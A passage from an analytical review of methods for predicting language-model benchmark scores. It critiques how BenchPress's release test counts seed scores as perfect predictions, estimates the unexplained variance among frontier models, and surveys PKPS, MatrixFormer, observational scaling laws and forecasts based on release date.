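The effect is easy to work out. Suppose a model has $n$ scores and the test reveals $k$ of them, a share $z = k/n$. The zeros fill the bottom $z$ of the sorted list. The median of the whole list is then this quantile of the real errors:

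$$\frac{0.5 - z}{1 - z}$$

With no seeds it is 0.5, the ordinary median. With ten seeds it is 0.41 for GPT-5, which has 67 scores, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, which has 40.

For Grok 3 Beta, the reported error falls at about the 0.045 quantile of the real prediction errors. The model has 21 scores. Ten are seeds, which count as zero errors, and the other 11 are predicted. The median of 21 errors is the 11th smallest, so the reported error in each run is the smallest of the 11 real errors. The 0.5 points in the table therefore reflect BenchPress's best prediction for Grok 3 Beta and give very little information about a typical one.

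If the published numbers follow this rule, models with few scores should look much better with ten seeds, but hardly any better with one. Splitting the 27 targets by how many scores they have gives exactly that:

| Scores per model | Number of models | Median error, 1 seed | Median error, 5 seeds | Median error, 10 seeds | Percentile of real errors reported with 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
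| 21 to 28 | 10 | 9.3 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 5th to 22nd |
| 30 to 39 | 7 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 25th to 33rd |
| 40 to 79 | 10 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 33rd to 43rd |

The groups are about equally hard to predict with one seed, but with ten, predictions appear almost three times as accurate for the models with the fewest scores as for those with the most. Ten seeds contain about as much information about a model with 25 scores as about one with 70, so it's hard to see what other than the zeros could produce this pattern.

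To undo the effect, one has to assume a shape for the errors. If they follow an exponential distribution, where large errors become steadily rarer, the real median is the reported one multiplied by

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(2(1-z))}$$

For GPT-5 with ten seeds, the factor is 1.30, which raises 4.2 points to 5.5. For Grok 3 Beta it is about 15, which is far too large to trust for that model, but a few such cases have little effect on a median over 27 models. Another reasonable assumption is a half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve. The true distribution is probably between the exponential and the half-normal, because the 90% intervals in the random-gap test reached about 2.9 times the median error on each side. That ratio is 3.3 for an exponential distribution and 2.4 for a half-normal one.

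| Seed scores | Reported median error | Corrected, exponential errors | Corrected, half-normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

These estimates are rough, and recomputing the errors without the zeros would be better, but they change the conclusion about how many scores to measure. The gain from one seed to five is still about 3 points. The gain from five to ten is only 0.2 to 0.6 points, compared with 2.3 in the published figures.

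After the correction, new releases also look harder to predict than random gaps, and their errors are about a third larger (6.1 to 6.5 points with five seeds, compared with 4.6). The comparison somewhat favors the random-gap test, which leaves half of a model's scores visible, usually more than five.

### What the test leaves out

The date range starts after OpenAI's first reasoning models, for lack of older data, and ends before the newest models in the matrix. Zeng and Papailiopoulos excluded the newest models because their scores would be predicted from nearly the whole matrix, "rather than a meaningfully historical" one. This reason isn't very convincing, because someone predicting a new frontier model's scores on its release day also has nearly the whole matrix. GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 would therefore have been a good target.

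The targets also have unusually many scores, since each needed more than 20 to be included. About ten models from the same months had too few, including Claude Opus 4.1 and gpt-oss-120B. The rule makes sense when ten scores have to serve as seeds, but it excludes models that few people have evaluated, whose missing scores people would most want to impute.

A smaller problem is that the test drops any cell for which BenchPress gives no usable prediction. This can happen when no older model has a score on the benchmark, so some of the newest benchmarks may never count against the method.

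The cutoff date also apparently applies to models and not to individual scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is older than DeepSeek-R1, so its scores can be used to predict R1's. Those scores can include results on the AIME 2025 problems, which students first saw after R1 came out. A forecaster on the day of R1's release would have had fewer scores to work with. Nothing suggests that this changes the errors much, but it makes the test easier than the real task.

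The test's random seeds make prediction harder than it would be in practice, because a person testing a new model can choose which benchmarks to run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built sets by repeatedly adding the benchmark that reduced the error most. The best five they found were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions), Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with an error of 3.9 points. Five cheap benchmarks did nearly as well, with an error of 4.5 points: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot (a coding test), MATH-500 and AIME 2026. Both sets clearly beat randomly chosen benchmarks.

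These figures, too, count measured scores as zero errors, but the effect is limited. Five benchmarks with 84 models each can supply at most 420 of the 2,604 scores, so 3.9 points is at worst about the 40th percentile of the errors on the predicted scores. Counting these zeros may also bias the search toward benchmarks that many models have scores on. The more serious limitation is that the search chose the benchmarks and measured the error on the same matrix, with each model's contemporaries still in it, so 3.9 points is not the error to expect for a model released next month.

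### Why strong models look easy to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores in the matrix, predicted them, and tested which properties of a model went with larger errors. The errors differed about 40-fold between the best and worst predicted models. Models with higher median scores were easier to predict (p < 0.001), although one might expect the opposite if models beyond the old range are hard to predict. Reasoning models were also easier to predict (p = 0.003 for the error in points).

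Part of the first result comes from converting logits to percentages. A prediction that is half a logit too high turns a true 50% into 62%, a miss of 12 points, but it turns 90% into 94% and 97% into 98%. BenchPress's errors in points are therefore small for a model that scores near the ceiling on most of its benchmarks, even if BenchPress estimates that model's ability no better. The error as a percentage of the true score shrinks even faster, because the true score is larger.

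The rest is probably due to the other models in the matrix. In May 2026, most of them were recent reasoning models, so a strong reasoning model had many rows like its own. The hide-half test also keeps every model released later. When BenchPress predicts o3's scores in this test, the matrix contains GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so o3, which was near the top when it was new, is now somewhere in the middle. The test measures how well BenchPress fills gaps in the records of strong models, not how well it predicts a strong model when it first appears.

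The release test allows a comparison of reasoning and ordinary models without the later models. The matrix labels 19 of the test's 27 targets as reasoning models and 8 as ordinary ones. With one seed score, the median error was 9.9 points for the reasoning models and 7.4 for the ordinary ones. With five, it was 5.0 and 4.7. Reasoning models were therefore no longer easier to predict, and with one seed score they were harder. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because there were only eight ordinary models and several of the 19 reasoning models came out when the matrix had few others like them. But it fits the idea that reasoning models were easy to predict because there were so many of them.

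Two of the other experiments support the same conclusion. In the first, described earlier, removing a model's close peers raised the error. In the second, Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested recency by sorting the 84 models by release date into three equal groups and predicting the newest group from either the oldest or the middle one, with three seeds for each target. Predictions from the middle group had lower errors (p = 0.002).

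Both training groups had 28 models, so the difference isn't due to the amount of data. The oldest group ends around February 2025 and the newest begins around September, about half a year later. However, the middle group is also closer to the targets in ability and contains more reasoning models, so the experiment can't separate the effects of recency and similarity. This may not matter in practice, because the models most similar to a new release are usually recent.

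Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran 32 tests, and the results for model type, score level, peers and recency remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. They are correlations, though, and the tests don't cover properties that the matrix doesn't record, such as architecture or training recipe.

One result favors BenchPress on very recent models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the newest 17 models together, all from December 2025 or later. They then used the older models and two thirds of each new model's scores to predict the rest, using Soft-Impute, a simpler low-rank method, with different numbers of factors. Two factors still worked best in logits, while one, two and three did about equally well in raw percentages. So the newest models hadn't introduced a third dimension that this method could use, as they might have if they were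 good at something entirely new.

This is reassuring about the structure of the scores but less so about the errors, because the error can rise even if the best number of factors stays at two. The test also revealed two thirds of each target model's scores. Every model in the matrix has at least 15 scores, so the test revealed ten or more for each target and dozens for well-covered models. Few people have that many scores when a model comes out, unless its developer has already published a long list of results.

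These results are consistent if prediction error depends on how close a new model is to those in the table, in ability or in pattern of strengths. Today's strong models have close neighbors, and their errors are small. A model that is stronger than all earlier ones, or strong in a new way, has no close neighbors on its release day and gains them only as rivals catch up. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with benchmark questions show an extreme case, in which learning from weak models made errors much larger on strong ones.

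Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared BenchPress with the observational scaling laws of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which summarize each model by a few capability numbers from a fixed set of standard benchmarks and then fit a separate curve for each target benchmark. When scores were missing at random, BenchPress had the smaller error, 4.6 points compared with 5.9. But they say that the scaling laws are better for predicting a stronger model from weaker ones alone, and that BenchPress isn't meant for that case. They didn't compare the two methods on new releases.

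### Newer methods

Two methods from 2026 use more than a low-rank fit, but neither has a published result that clearly shows how well it works on new frontier models.

Helm and colleagues built the Product Kernel Perspective Space (PKPS), which predicts scores from the text of models' answers. Most earlier methods of this kind need the models to have answered the same questions. PKPS also works when they have answered different ones, because it compares answers to similar questions. An embedding model turns every question and every answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The similarity between models $i$ and $i'$ is then

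$$A_{ii'} = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{l} k_Q(u_j,u_l)\,k_R(x_{ij},x_{i'l})}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l} k_Q(u_j,u_l)}$$

Here $j$ runs over the questions that model $i$ answered and $l$ over those that model $i'$ answered. $k_Q$ is the similarity of two questions, and $k_R$ is the similarity of the two models' answers to them. The result is a weighted average of answer similarity, with most of the weight on pairs of nearly identical questions. PKPS converts these similarities into distances, maps each model to a point in eight-dimensional space, and predicts a missing score from the five nearest models that have a score on that benchmark.

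Helm and colleagues tested this on the same two collections as before, HELM and Every Eval Ever, a community archive of evaluation results. The average errors when the model had answered none of the task's questions, with half of the task scores available, were:

| Method | HELM, 93 models | HELM, 10 models | Every Eval Ever, 45 models | Every Eval Ever, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank completion | 10.5 | 13.9 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
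| PKPS | 10.4 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Weighted average of the two | 10.0 | 12.0 | 6.9 | 8.1 |

PKPS helps most when there are few models to learn from. On HELM with all 93 models, the combined method's advantage over low-rank completion was not statistically significant. The benefit with small groups could matter for new kinds of model, which have few relatives at first, but the experiment didn't test that case, because the ten models were just a smaller group that didn't differ from the target in kind or release date.

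The missing cells were chosen at random, which Helm and colleagues list as a limitation because real gaps depend on a model's developer, release date and expected performance. The researchers did exclude all other models from the target's developer, so PKPS couldn't rely on an earlier version of the same model. However, they kept other developers' models from the same months, and removing a developer's other models barely affects BenchPress, which suggests that the exclusion may not make the test much harder.

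The method's theoretical guarantees have a similar gap. They assume that the new model and the old ones are independent draws from one population of models, which isn't true of a frontier model built to beat the rest. Prediction from neighbors has a related problem in practice. To predict missing cells, PKPS first subtracts a model offset and a benchmark offset from the scores, so it can still predict high scores overall for a strong new model. But it adjusts for the model's particular strengths using the five nearest models, so the prediction won't reflect a new strength that none of them has.

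PKPS also needs the text of the answers, which most public leaderboards don't provide. If someone has already run the model on a few of the benchmark's questions, combining PKPS with the plain average score on those questions works even better. With eight answers per task, the combination was off by 7.3 points on HELM and 5.0 on Every Eval Ever, but this test had results for every task, while the one above had results for only half of the tasks.

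The other new method, MatrixFormer, is a 78-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, trained it on more than a million artificial tables with missing cells and never on real data. Each cell is one input. Each layer updates a cell using first the other cells in its row, then those in its column. For each missing cell, the network outputs a probability distribution over possible values, and the mean of that distribution is the prediction. The network fills in a new table in one pass, without changing its weights.

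Saha and colleagues compared how well MatrixFormer and kernel ridge regression, a penalized regression that can fit curves, predict benchmark scores with a budget of 15 benchmarks. MatrixFormer explained more of the variance on two collections of scores, one of them an earlier BenchPress matrix, and less on MMLU and on MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings. The paper's main text doesn't say whether the predicted models were the newest or a random draw, so the comparison isn't evidence of how well either method predicts scores for new releases.

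MatrixFormer's training gives little reason to expect it to solve the problem. The four families of artificial tables in its main training phase vary in their low-rank structure and patterns of missing cells, and some of the tables contain extreme rows. The network learns to place an unusual row among others. But the rows have no order in time, so it doesn't learn that the newest row tends to be the strongest.

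The network did best on a task that resembles forecasting. In one test, it used a table of cigarette sales by state and year to predict a state's sales in some later years. The table held that state's earlier sales and the other states' sales, including those for the years being predicted. The network had the lowest error of the methods compared, including one designed for such data. The equivalent for a new language model would be predicting its scores from a table that already held its rivals' scores from the same month.

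## How much of the variation in scores cannot be predicted

Missing by 5 points is a small mistake on a benchmark where scores run from 10% to 90%, and a large one where every frontier model lands between 85% and 95%. The unexplained share puts both cases on one scale. For a set of models with true scores $s_m$ and predicted scores $\hat{s}_m$ on a benchmark, it is

$$U = \frac{\sum_m (s_m - \hat{s}_m)^2}{\sum_m (s_m - \bar{s})^2}$$

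where $\bar{s}$ is the average of the true scores. Perfect predictions give 0. Guessing the average for every model gives 1, and anything above 1 is worse than that guess. Statisticians more often report $R^2 = 1 - U$, the variance explained.

Published errors suggest that roughly 40% to 80% of the variance in new releases' scores cannot be predicted, and the share is probably higher among frontier models alone. By comparison, factor analyses of benchmark scores often report that one or two factors explain around 90% of the variance, leaving about 10% unexplained.

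### What counts as explained

The share of variation that cannot be predicted depends heavily on the baseline. On the HELM matrix, the median error was 2.9 points for BenchPress, 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median, and 19.3 for guessing one number for the whole table. If two sets of errors have similar distributions, the squared ratio of their medians approximates the unexplained share. BenchPress therefore leaves about 2% of the variation unexplained relative to the single number and about 49% relative to the benchmark medians. Most of the variation in a score table comes from some benchmarks being easier than others, which the column averages already show, so the share should be calculated using only the variation between models on the same benchmark.

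The share of variance that a factor analysis explains tends to overstate how much of the variance in hidden scores it would predict. The analysis computes a model's factors from all of its scores, then reports how well those factors reproduce the same scores. With three factors for three benchmarks, it reproduces every score without predicting any. To impute a hidden score, a method has to estimate the model's factors from its other scores and the benchmark's loadings from other models' scores, and both estimates add error.

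### Published factor analyses

The older studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models predate reasoning training. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 HELM tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one dominant factor across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite this study as finding that the factor explains 85% of the variance, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites it for a figure of 66%. The two figures may come from different analyses. By comparison, the first component of a set of human cognitive tests usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance.

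Newer studies disagree about as much. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The square of a benchmark's loading is the share of its variance that the factor explains, so the factor would leave about 42% unexplained for a benchmark near that minimum. In Krakauer's main analysis, which has only 19 models and 5 benchmarks, the first component explains 90% of the variance. The one-number fit by Ho and colleagues has an average $R^2$ of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40, which leaves 29% and 19% unexplained even though the fit used those same scores.

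The lowest figure comes from one of the broader collections. Greg Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that the first component captured only about half the variance. The second was barely larger than the second component of random data of the same shape, and the rest looked like noise. Burnham kept only benchmarks from 2023 onward and, before the analysis, filled in missing scores by averaging those of each model's five nearest neighbors. Scores filled in this way tend to follow the common pattern, so the first component's share could be lower than half in a complete table.

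Burnham also asks why a single dimension dominates. One possibility is a deep ability that raises every skill as it improves. The other is that the skills are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Past scores look almost the same either way. But if the correlation comes from developers spreading their effort evenly, it lasts only while they keep doing so, and the old pattern can't predict the scores of a model from a laboratory that concentrates on one skill. Burnham takes the second component, "Claudiness", as mild evidence for separate skills.

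### What small tables can show

Explained variance is highest for the BenchPress matrix. Because most of the matrix is empty, Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for blocks of models and benchmarks with no missing scores, subtracted each benchmark's average, and measured how much of the variance the largest components explained. The top two explained between 91% and 98%.

The two largest principal components of a small score table explain much of its variance partly because the table is small. Subtracting the column averages from a table of 6 models leaves at most 5 components, so the largest two must explain at least two fifths of the variance, even if the scores are pure noise. With 4 benchmarks there are at most 4 components, so the largest two explain at least half, however many models there are. Random data normally exceed these minimums because chance makes some components larger than others.

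The leftover variance is also too small as a measure of noise, because the components bend to fit it. The table of 6 models and 13 benchmarks has 78 scores, or 65 free numbers after subtracting 13 averages. Two components use up 32 of those 65. Dividing the leftover variance by the share of free numbers that remain, as an adjusted $R^2$ does, gives a rough correction:

| Models | Benchmarks | Two components explain | Minimum for any data | Left over | Left over, adjusted |
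|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 97.6% | 50% | 2.4% | 5% |
| 11 | 7 | 91.2% | 29% | 8.8% | 15% |
| 7 | 10 | 95.0% | 33% | 5.0% | 9% |
| 6 | 13 | 95.9% | 40% | 4.1% | 8% |

The two-factor pattern is clearly real, since all four results are far above the minimum. But the variance outside it is about twice what the published percentages suggest. Even this larger figure isn't a prediction error, because every score in the block helped determine the components.

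Correlations between pairs of benchmarks have the same problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the best single predictor of each benchmark, using only pairs with scores for at least five of the same models. The median correlation with the best predictor was 0.97. Two unrelated benchmarks with five shared models have about a 7% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.85. Among 50 unrelated candidates, at least one will almost certainly have a correlation that strong, and the chance that one is beyond ±0.97 is about one in four.

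GDPval, a benchmark of professional work tasks, and WideSearch, a test of web-search agents, have a correlation of 0.99 on five shared models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against drawing conclusions from this correlation. All five are frontier models, and whichever is strongest overall tends to lead on both benchmarks. Epoch AI compared pairs from a set of 17 benchmarks, not just each benchmark's closest match, and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (0.79 within a category such as mathematics and 0.68 between categories). Squaring 0.73 gives 53%, so one benchmark typically leaves nearly half of the variation in another's ranking unexplained.

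Krakauer's most interesting result rests on very few models. He repeated his analysis on four benchmarks (MMLU, HumanEval and the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH) within separate periods:

| Period | Models | First component explains | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 0.72 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.90 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.73 |
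| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 0.43 |

He interprets the drop to 64% as general capability splitting up with the arrival of reasoning models, which fits the argument about new kinds of model. He also notes that four models can't confirm a second factor. He counts a component as a factor if it explains more than one benchmark's worth of variance, and a second component does so only in the periods with three and four models. With three models there are only two components, so the second has to explain all the variance the first doesn't. Saturation could have contributed too. When the best models approach a benchmark's ceiling, the differences between their scores are mostly noise, but standardizing gives that benchmark the same weight as the others.

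### The narrow range at the frontier

The unexplained share depends as much on how widely the models' scores vary as on the size of the errors. As an illustration, suppose a method's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the unexplained share is 25/400, or 6%. Among frontier models whose scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, errors of the same size give an unexplained share of 25/36, or 69%.

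Errors and spread both shrink in points near the ceiling, so the unexplained share of the variance doesn't fall. At a score of about 95%, an error of 0.5 logits is 2.4 points and a spread of 0.6 logits is 2.9 points, and the unexplained share is again 69%.

Most published correlations between benchmarks pool models from several years. Krakauer notes that this inflates the correlations, because early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own correlations. Pooling helps explain why benchmarks such as FrontierMath correlate so highly with others, even where current models rank differently on them.

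Ho and colleagues' capability estimates give an idea of the real spread, at least for late 2025. The 17 notable models in their table range from 1.40 for Claude 2.0 to 2.65 for GPT-5, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The ten best models were all within about 0.2 of each other. If those ten are evenly spaced, their standard deviation is about 0.06, so their variance in general capability is only about a thirtieth of the whole table's.

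This can be applied to their best $R^2$ of 0.81. Suppose the errors stay the same and the explained part of the variance shrinks thirtyfold. The unexplained share then rises from 19% to

$$\frac{0.19}{0.19 + 0.81/30} \approx 88\%$$

So a method that knows only a model's general capability could appear very accurate across the whole history of language models and still predict almost nothing about how ten current competing models differ on a given benchmark. Additional factors could explain some of the 88%, and the errors among the top ten may be smaller than average, so the true figure could be well below 88%.

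The spread of scores among frontier models also changes quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, six frontier models had a standard deviation of 0.15 points in spring 2026, and by September two were more than 30 points apart. A wider spread lowers the unexplained share of variation only if the prediction errors don't grow with it, and on ARC-AGI-3 they would have grown.

Prediction errors can change which of two models looks better. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared pairs of models on the same benchmark, with a BenchPress prediction in place of at least one of the two scores. BenchPress ordered 83.8% of all pairs correctly, and 92.1% of the pairs whose true scores differ by at least 5 points. About 23% of the pairs are closer than that. Together, the two accuracies imply that BenchPress ordered only about 56% of these close pairs correctly, which is little better than chance. This estimate is rough because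 the published accuracies are medians over benchmarks. BenchPress was also less accurate at the top of the leaderboards, where it recovered 72% of the true top tenth of models, compared with 84% of the top 30%.

### Noise between runs and between harnesses

Part of the unexplained share would remain even with a perfect method. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. If it answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and the benchmark has $N$ questions, the standard deviation of its score between runs is

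$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add no unpredictable variation to its score. Suppose the model has an even chance of answering a fifth of the questions correctly, and its results on the rest are certain.

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 1.6 points |
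| AIME 2026 | 30 | 4.1 points |
| MathArena Apex 2025 | 12 | 6.5 points |

The middle of this range fits the 1 to 3 points that Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite for repeated runs. If frontier models' reported scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, run-to-run noise would make up 7% of the variance on GPQA Diamond and 46% on AIME 2026. No method could get the unexplained share below those figures. Averaging four runs would cut the noise variance to a quarter, and some developers average several runs. An example record in the BenchPress data lists GPT-5.2 at 100.0% on AIME 2025 in OpenAI's release post and at 99.0% in a model card. A single run on 30 problems can't produce 99%, so that figure is presumably an average.

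Differences between harnesses can change scores by more than 5 points. In an extreme case, GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores are 37 points apart. These errors are systematic, so averaging more runs doesn't remove them, and a method given only names and scores can't correct for them. Running every model in the same harness would remove them, and a method that was also given the harness for each score could learn some of the differences.

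BenchPress's median error of 4.6 points on random gaps corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 6.9 points if errors follow a bell curve, or 9.4 points if large misses are more common, as in an exponential distribution. The mean squared error is therefore between 47 and 89. Run-to-run noise with a standard deviation of 2 points contributes 4. If scores from two harnesses typically differ by 5 points, each score contributes about 12.5. By this rough estimate, these two sources contribute 16.5 together, so roughly two thirds to four fifths of the squared error comes from elsewhere.

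Some of the remainder comes from having too few scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many of a benchmark's other scores BenchPress was given. Its median error fell from 5.8 points with 5 known scores to 5.0 with 10, but only to 4.7 with 20. Stricter rules for including models and benchmarks raised the filled share of the matrix from 23% to 48% and lowered the median error from 4.6 to 3.8. But the stricter rules left only 53 models and 53 benchmarks, which may be easier to predict.

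The rest comes from strengths and weaknesses that two factors don't capture. *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, measured these. In its language-understanding tests, models differed by about 15 points in overall strength, which accounted for two thirds of all the variance. In its reasoning tests, models differed by only about 6 points in overall strength, but a model's result on a particular benchmark typically differed from its overall level by about 12. Knowing a model's overall strength would therefore leave about 81% of the differences between models on a single reasoning benchmark unexplained. Run-to-run noise is an unlikely cause, because each model took the benchmarks in several languages and its departures from its overall level carried over from one language to another.

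Using more than two factors doesn't help BenchPress here, because most cells are empty and estimating a third factor adds more error than it removes. This part of the unexplained variation should shrink as people fill in the matrix, unlike the noise between runs.

### Estimates for new releases

Zeng and Papailiopoulos report prediction errors for new releases in points, but not the share of variation left unexplained. Ho and colleagues report $R^2$ values for scores they had already used in their fit, and Krakauer and Epoch AI analyze the structure of existing scores without predicting hidden ones. The best available estimate therefore has to come from the published errors.

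The table below shows BenchPress's squared error divided by the squared error of guessing each benchmark's average or median. The low estimate assumes that both sets of errors follow a bell curve. The high estimate assumes that only the guesses' errors do, and that BenchPress's errors are exponential, with more large misses.

| Test | BenchPress's median error | Median error of the guess | Unexplained share, low | Unexplained share, high |
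|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gaps, Every Eval Ever | 2.9 | 7.0 | 17% | 32% |
| Random gaps, BenchPress matrix | 4.6 | 10.0 | 21% | 40% |
| Random gaps, HELM | 2.9 | 4.1 | 49% | 92% |
| New releases, five seed scores | 6.1 to 6.5 | 10.0 | 37% | 79% |

The last row uses errors corrected for seed scores that counted as perfect predictions. Without the correction, the low estimate would be 23%. With only one seed score, even the low estimate is about 90%, so the prediction is hardly more accurate than using the benchmark's average.

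The 10.0 points in the last row come from the random-gap test, because nobody has published the equivalent figure for the 27 new releases. Those releases are fairly varied, ranging from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5, but all came out within one year. If their scores vary less than those in the whole matrix, the unexplained share is higher than the table shows.

For frontier models alone, 37% is best treated as a lower bound on the unexplained share. The low estimate for new releases implies a typical error of 9 points, which would put the unexplained share above 100% in the illustration with a standard deviation of 6. Errors near the ceiling are smaller than 9 points, so this overstates the problem on easy benchmarks. Still, averaging a few rivals' scores on a benchmark could predict the new model's score as well as imputation does.

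Zeng and Papailiopoulos have released their matrix and code, so the share would be easy to calculate directly. Someone could rerun the release test without counting the seed scores, then divide each benchmark's squared errors by the variance among frontier models released in the same few months. They could also report the result in logits, which would keep benchmarks with scores near 50% from dominating the total.

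## Adding information from outside the score matrix

A new model with no close peer in the score matrix still has a release date, usually an announcement or technical report, and sometimes a published amount of training compute. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest that such facts could help predict an unusual model's scores before any have been measured. Published tests partly support this. Outside facts help most when a model has two or fewer scores. Once it has several, those scores usually predict the rest better than compute or release date does.

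### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the compute used to train it. It works well within a family of models trained the same way at different sizes. Suppose a family's models score 12% (−2 logits) on a benchmark after 10²² training operations and 50% (0 logits) after 10²³. The trend then predicts 88% (2 logits) after 10²⁴. But a developer with better training data might reach 50% after only 10²². A single trend fitted to both families would predict the same score for the two models trained with 10²² operations, even though their actual scores are 2 logits apart.

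Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid this by replacing compute with capability measures built from benchmark scores. They collected results on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, for 77 base models, which have had no later training to follow instructions. Fewer than 1% of the results were missing. Principal component analysis reduced each model's eight scores to three capability measures $S_{m1}$, $S_{m2}$ and $S_{m3}$, each a weighted sum of the scores. For each target benchmark, they then fitted

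$$\text{score}(m) = h\,\sigma(\beta_1 S_{m1} + \beta_2 S_{m2} + \beta_3 S_{m3} + \alpha)$$

where $h$ is the highest reachable score, which came out at 100% in most cases. Despite the method's name, this prediction doesn't use compute. Compute enters the theory because the main capability measure rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within each family.

To test the method on stronger models, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. The targets included tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The capability measures predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did. The curves could often predict where scores would jump, even when fitted to models that scored only slightly above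 chance.

They also used curves fitted to weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, meaning a model that takes many actions in sequence to complete a task. The predictions were close on two agent benchmarks. But only the top 10% of models on each benchmark were held out, so this result is based on a handful of models. The researchers ran a better test by publishing their fitted curves in May 2024 and comparing them that September with 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the predictions were accurate, though those for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off.

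The method avoids two of the errors that low-rank completion makes on strong models. Every model has scores on the same eight benchmarks, so the comparison group doesn't change from column to column, and the regression has no penalty that pulls strong models toward the average. But the eight benchmarks have ceilings too, so they need to be replaced as models improve. GPT-4 already scored 96% on ARC-Challenge and 95% on HellaSwag, two of the eight, so later models could hardly improve on them. Fitting the curves also requires some models that score above the floor. For three harder benchmarks, Ruan and colleagues had to include stronger models in the fit to get enough scores that weren't trivially low.

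Public score tables rarely have the complete block of results that the method needs. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got the 5.9-point error on the BenchPress matrix, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress itself, by building the measures from the eight benchmarks with the most scores, after imputing the missing ones. When they built the measures from the whole imputed matrix, the error was 12.2 points, worse than guessing each benchmark's average. One reason is that the curve has at least four parameters to fit per benchmark, and some benchmarks had only two known scores.

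Zeng and Papailiopoulos still think the scaling laws are better for a stronger model with no peers in the table. This fits how the two methods work, but they didn't test this claim on their 27 new releases.

Someone could also collect the missing data by running older models on the benchmark. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while randomly chosen models did much worse. But anyone who can afford to run 12 older models on a benchmark can usually afford to run the new one on it. The method is more useful for models that nobody outside the developer can access yet, or that don't exist yet.

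### Forecasts from the release date

A release date is the one fact available for almost every model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates to forecast the scores of future agents. The study came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and MATS, a research training program.

Their method has two steps. It first fits a straight line to the Elo ratings of frontier models over time. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses and vote for the better one. It then fits an S-shaped curve from Elo to benchmark score, using all models:

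$$\text{Elo} = c \cdot \text{date} + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e \cdot \text{Elo} + f)$$

The method requires no scores from the future model. However, it gives the same forecast for every frontier model released on the same day, so it can't predict how those models will differ.

Pimpale and colleagues fit predictors to earlier releases and tested them on later ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. They first measured how well each kind of information predicts a benchmark score once that information is known for the new model. The model's scores on other benchmarks, summarized by their first principal component, were the best predictor, with a root-mean-square error of 6.8 points. The error was 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for training compute and 14.6 for release date.

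The second test covered the whole route from an input to the scores of frontier models:

| Route to the benchmark score | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|
| Date, then first principal component | 8.2 |
| Date, then Elo | 9.5 |
| Compute, then first principal component | 10.5 |
| Compute directly | 11.9 |
| Date directly | 12.5 |
| Compute, then Elo | 19.7 |

The forecasts use Elo as an intermediate step because nearly all frontier models have an Elo rating, whereas many lack the benchmark scores needed for the principal component. Some test windows were only two months long, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

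A February 2025 paper forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified. An agent's score depends on elicitation, the effort that goes into its tools, prompts and number of attempts. For the low-elicitation forecast, the researchers ran 17 models in a simple setup with a command line, Python and a file editor, limited to 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks this way, while the best public agent using the same model solved 62.2%. The forecast was 54% for low-elicitation agents and 87% for the best agents.

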